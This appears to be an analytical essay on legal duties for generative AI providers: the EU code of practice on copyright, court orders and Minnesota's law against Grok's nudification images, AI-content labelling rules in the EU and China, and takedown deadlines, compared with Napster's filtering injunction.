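In its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, the European Union asks developers to prevent some infringing outputs before anyone complains. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, can do many different tasks. Much of the code's copyright chapter is about training. Developers promise not to bypass paywalls when collecting material from the web, to avoid known piracy sites, and to respect machine-readable notices from owners who do not want their work used.

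Two of the promises concern what happens afterward. Developers must use appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards to stop their models from reproducing protected training material in an infringing way, and forbid infringing uses in their terms. They must also appoint a contact for copyright owners and handle properly supported complaints diligently and within a reasonable time.

The first promise covers only material the model was trained on. A developer that has kept its training texts can index them and check answers for long exact copies, without waiting for owners to send reference copies. It would not have to recognise a still that a subscriber uploads from a film that was never in the training material. The code is less clear on whether a new picture of Chewbacca "reproduces" the training pictures, which is the hardest question about characters.

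The code is voluntary, but since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. The deadline is later for models already on the market. Developers must show compliance either by signing the code or in some other way. In August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce this duty with fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

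The first published list of signatories, in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta had refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Midjourney was not on the list.

Signing the code does not protect a developer from copyright owners. OpenAI lost to GEMA in Munich a few months after signing, and the code does not limit the remedies a court can order. The code also does not state how many copies may get through. Like Anthropic's agreement with the music publishers, it relies on complaints to expose bad safeguards. A regulator could easily show that a developer has no safeguards or never answers complaints, but would have trouble proving that a mediocre filter was disproportionately weak.

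### Refusing a whole category

A provider that must refuse a whole category of output does not need a list of works. Courts and regulators tried imposing this kind of duty in 2026 for sexual images made by Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI.

Starting in late December 2025, users of Musk's social network X could edit pictures on the site with Grok. Many used it to undress people in photos. The nonprofit Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated from a sample that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. xAI restricted the feature to paying users on January 9 and added technical restrictions later that month.

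Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that fights online abuse, did not think the restrictions worked and took xAI and two X companies to court. The Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026) of March 26 prohibited xAI from producing images that undress residents of the Netherlands without their explicit consent, and from producing sexual images of children there. It also barred the X companies from offering Grok on X while xAI was violating the order. Each company faces a fine of €100,000 for each day it fails to comply, up to €10 million.

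The companies argued that users made the images and Grok was only a tool. The judge replied that xAI controlled what Grok could do and was therefore the right party to prevent unlawful images, whether or not it was liable for them. The claim about undressing relied on data protection law, so Offlimits did not have to establish who legally makes the image, which the studios may have to do in their case against Midjourney.

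The companies' evidence of compliance was poor. On March 6 their lawyers wrote that they "categorically reject any suggestion" that Grok allowed such images. Three days later, Offlimits used Grok to turn a photograph of a real man into a video of him undressing, and Grok did not check whether he had agreed. The companies answered that Grok refused when they tried the same prompts. They had not tried prompts that specified a child's age, because making such images is illegal. The judge was not satisfied, and noted that the companies had also argued that a 100% guarantee was technically impossible.

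That argument resembles Napster's, and it also failed. The judge did not permit any set number of failures, reasoning that the companies would owe nothing if they prevented the images as thoroughly as they claimed. The order therefore has a narrow target but is strict about errors. The daily fine softens it somewhat, because the fine is the same for one missed image as for a thousand on the same day, and it stops growing after 100 days. However, a company that has already missed one image has less reason to prevent more that day.

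xAI had to explain in writing how it had complied, but the judge did not require an independent test. Such a letter would prove little by itself, given what Offlimits was able to make three days after the earlier one. The location of the victim creates another difficulty. Offlimits (2026) argues that Grok can no longer undress anyone in the world, because it does not check where the person in a picture lives.

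Minnesota's broader ban took effect on August 1, 2026. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) quotes the state's definition, which covers images that show an intimate part of an identifiable person that was not visible in the original. The image must be realistic enough for a reasonable person to believe that the intimate part belongs to the person shown. A company can face a penalty of $500,000 for each violation.

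This definition is easier for software to apply than the Dutch one because it doesn't depend on consent, which no filter can detect in a picture. The software can compare an uploaded photograph with the edited version and refuse if the edit exposes more of the body. But it will also refuse people who want such pictures of themselves. According to Gizmodo's *xAI Loses Legal Battle Against Minnesota Nudification Law*, xAI complained that the ban could cover shirtless men, harmless swimwear pictures, and a satirical image of two politicians as sumo wrestlers. The worry about swimwear is plausible because the state's definition of intimate parts includes the breast and inner thigh. The sumo picture may be safe if no reasonable viewer would think it real.

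xAI is not alone in objecting. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, condemned Grok and other nudification tools but called the law "ridiculously overbroad". On September 4 a federal judge refused to suspend it, partly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue, as the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026) explains. He did not decide whether the law was constitutional, and xAI appealed.

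xAI had meanwhile changed its product. Ticong (2026), in *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok*, reports the company's statement that it had disabled nudification for users in the state and was moderating over 10% more of their image-editing prompts. This suggests that a provider can restrict a category quickly when each failure is expensive. But the 10% figure, like Napster's counts of entries in its filter, measures activity and not how many forbidden images still got through. The restriction also depends on where the user is, so it does not stop someone in Wisconsin from undressing a Minnesotan.

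Regulators have moved more slowly. Ofcom (2026), the British communications regulator, opened an investigation of X on January 12, and the European Commission opened one two weeks later. The Commission's investigation was still open on December 3, according to Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*. The Digital Services Act required X to assess the risks of its service, but Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok as a risk. An EU ban on nudification tools took effect the week of December 3. The European Parliament had backed the ban by 569 votes to 45 on the day of the Dutch ruling, according to The Brussels Times' *Court bans Grok from publishing deepfake nudes without consent* (2026).

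A copyright version of this duty would need a category that software can recognise without judging infringement. For example, a court could order a provider to stop its chatbot from outputting more than two lines of any song. The provider would not need to know who owned the song, but it would have to block old folk songs and licensed lyrics too. "No film characters" would be a much worse category, since it would include Robin Hood and Dracula, whom anyone may draw.

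### Labelling what AI makes

Labeling requires even less recognition, because a provider always knows that its own model made the picture. The EU's AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a form that software can read, as far as is technically feasible. People who publish deepfakes must disclose that AI made or altered them. These rules began to apply in August 2026, with a few extra months for generators already on the market.

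China's rules, in force since September 1, 2025, require visible or audible labels on many kinds of AI-generated content and a hidden label in the file's metadata. Platforms must look for the hidden label when a user posts a file. If they find none but detect signs of AI, they must mark the file as suspected AI content. A user can ask the provider for a copy without the visible label, but the provider must first explain the user's responsibilities and then keep a record for at least six months.

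A provider can label practically everything it generates, so it can meet this duty with close to the zero error rate that Napster could not reach. The label may not last, though. A screenshot usually loses the metadata, and someone can crop out a visible mark. A watermark embedded in the image is harder to remove, but users of an open-weight model may be able to turn off the watermarking.

A label also identifies where a picture came from, which doesn't determine whether it infringes a copyright. An infringing picture of Chewbacca and an original picture of a furry astronaut would carry the same label if the same model made both. The label could help a studio trace a picture to the service that produced it, and could prevent a buyer from mistaking it for official artwork. But labeling an infringing picture would not make it lawful, and a human artist's copy can infringe without carrying a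 label at all.

### The duties compared

Napster's order is in the first row for comparison.

| Duty | Target | Trigger | Deadline | What the provider must identify | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Napster's modified injunction | Noticed songs | Title, artist, file name and certificate | Three business days | Every file containing the song | Renamed files |
| Take It Down Act | Intimate images published without consent | Victim's request | 48 hours | The reported image and known identical copies | New or altered images |
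| EU code's copyright chapter | Infringing copies of training material | Signing the code; owners' complaints | None for safeguards; a reasonable time for complaints | Copies of training material, within proportionate limits | No measure of adequate safeguards |
| Dutch order on Grok | Undressing Dutch residents; sexual images of children | Every relevant request | Immediate | A real person, undressing and consent; or a child | Prompts that get past the filter |
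| Minnesota's ban | Realistic nudification of identifiable people | Every relevant request | From August 1, 2026 | A real person and a newly exposed body part | Blocks some consensual or harmless images |
| EU and Chinese labels | AI-generated content | Each new output | Before delivery or publication, depending on the label | Only that AI made it | Lost labels; no information about infringement |

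Compliance with the Take It Down Act is the easiest to check, since anyone who has the request and the removal time can do it. The category bans prevent more harm because they apply before an image exists, but they bring back the problem of testing a generator.

### A picture regenerated minutes after removal

Critics of a narrow duty can point out that a user can generate a replacement for a deleted image almost at once. Suppose a man posts an AI-generated nude image of a colleague. She reports it immediately, and the platform removes it just before its 48-hour deadline. He generates a different one and posts it two minutes later. Because the new image is not an identical copy, she has to send another request, and the platform gets another 48 hours.

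If this continues, an image of her will be online for 2,880 of every 2,882 minutes, or 99.9% of the time, even though the platform meets every deadline. If it removed each image within an hour, one would still be online about 97% of the time. A removal duty alone is therefore too weak against a persistent user. For copyright, the EU's Article 17 also requires platforms to try to keep removed works from returning, but software that checks only for the old image can miss a newly generated one.

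The platform can do better by acting on the account as well as the image. It could suspend the man after the second report. The image service could also fingerprint the photograph he uploaded and refuse to edit it again. This could work even though the outputs differ each time, because he may start from the same photograph. He could find another photograph, so fingerprinting works best alongside a ban on the whole category.

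Such a ban can work even with an imperfect filter. Suppose the filter misses 1% of attempts to undress someone, and the service closes an account after ten refusals. If each attempt independently has that 1% chance of succeeding, a user has about a 10% chance of getting an image before losing the account. The user might open another account or find a wording that works every time, but can no longer replace the image every two minutes.

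Copyright is harder because there is often no uploaded photograph to block. To stop subscribers from generating another picture of Chewbacca after one is deleted, Midjourney would have to recognise the character, which goes beyond removing a reported item. For a famous character, that is a reasonable step after a report. The provider would then have to watch only for that character rather than for everything the studio owns.

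For an obscure character or a borrowed plot, removal after a complaint may be all that a provider can do accurately. A retelling of a novel could return in different words within a minute, and the author would have to complain again. That is a real weakness, but a broader duty would require a filter to determine how much of a plot people may reuse. Until a filter can do that reliably, it would be better to leave such cases to complaints and damages, and require stronger filtering only for verbatim copies and recognisable characters.
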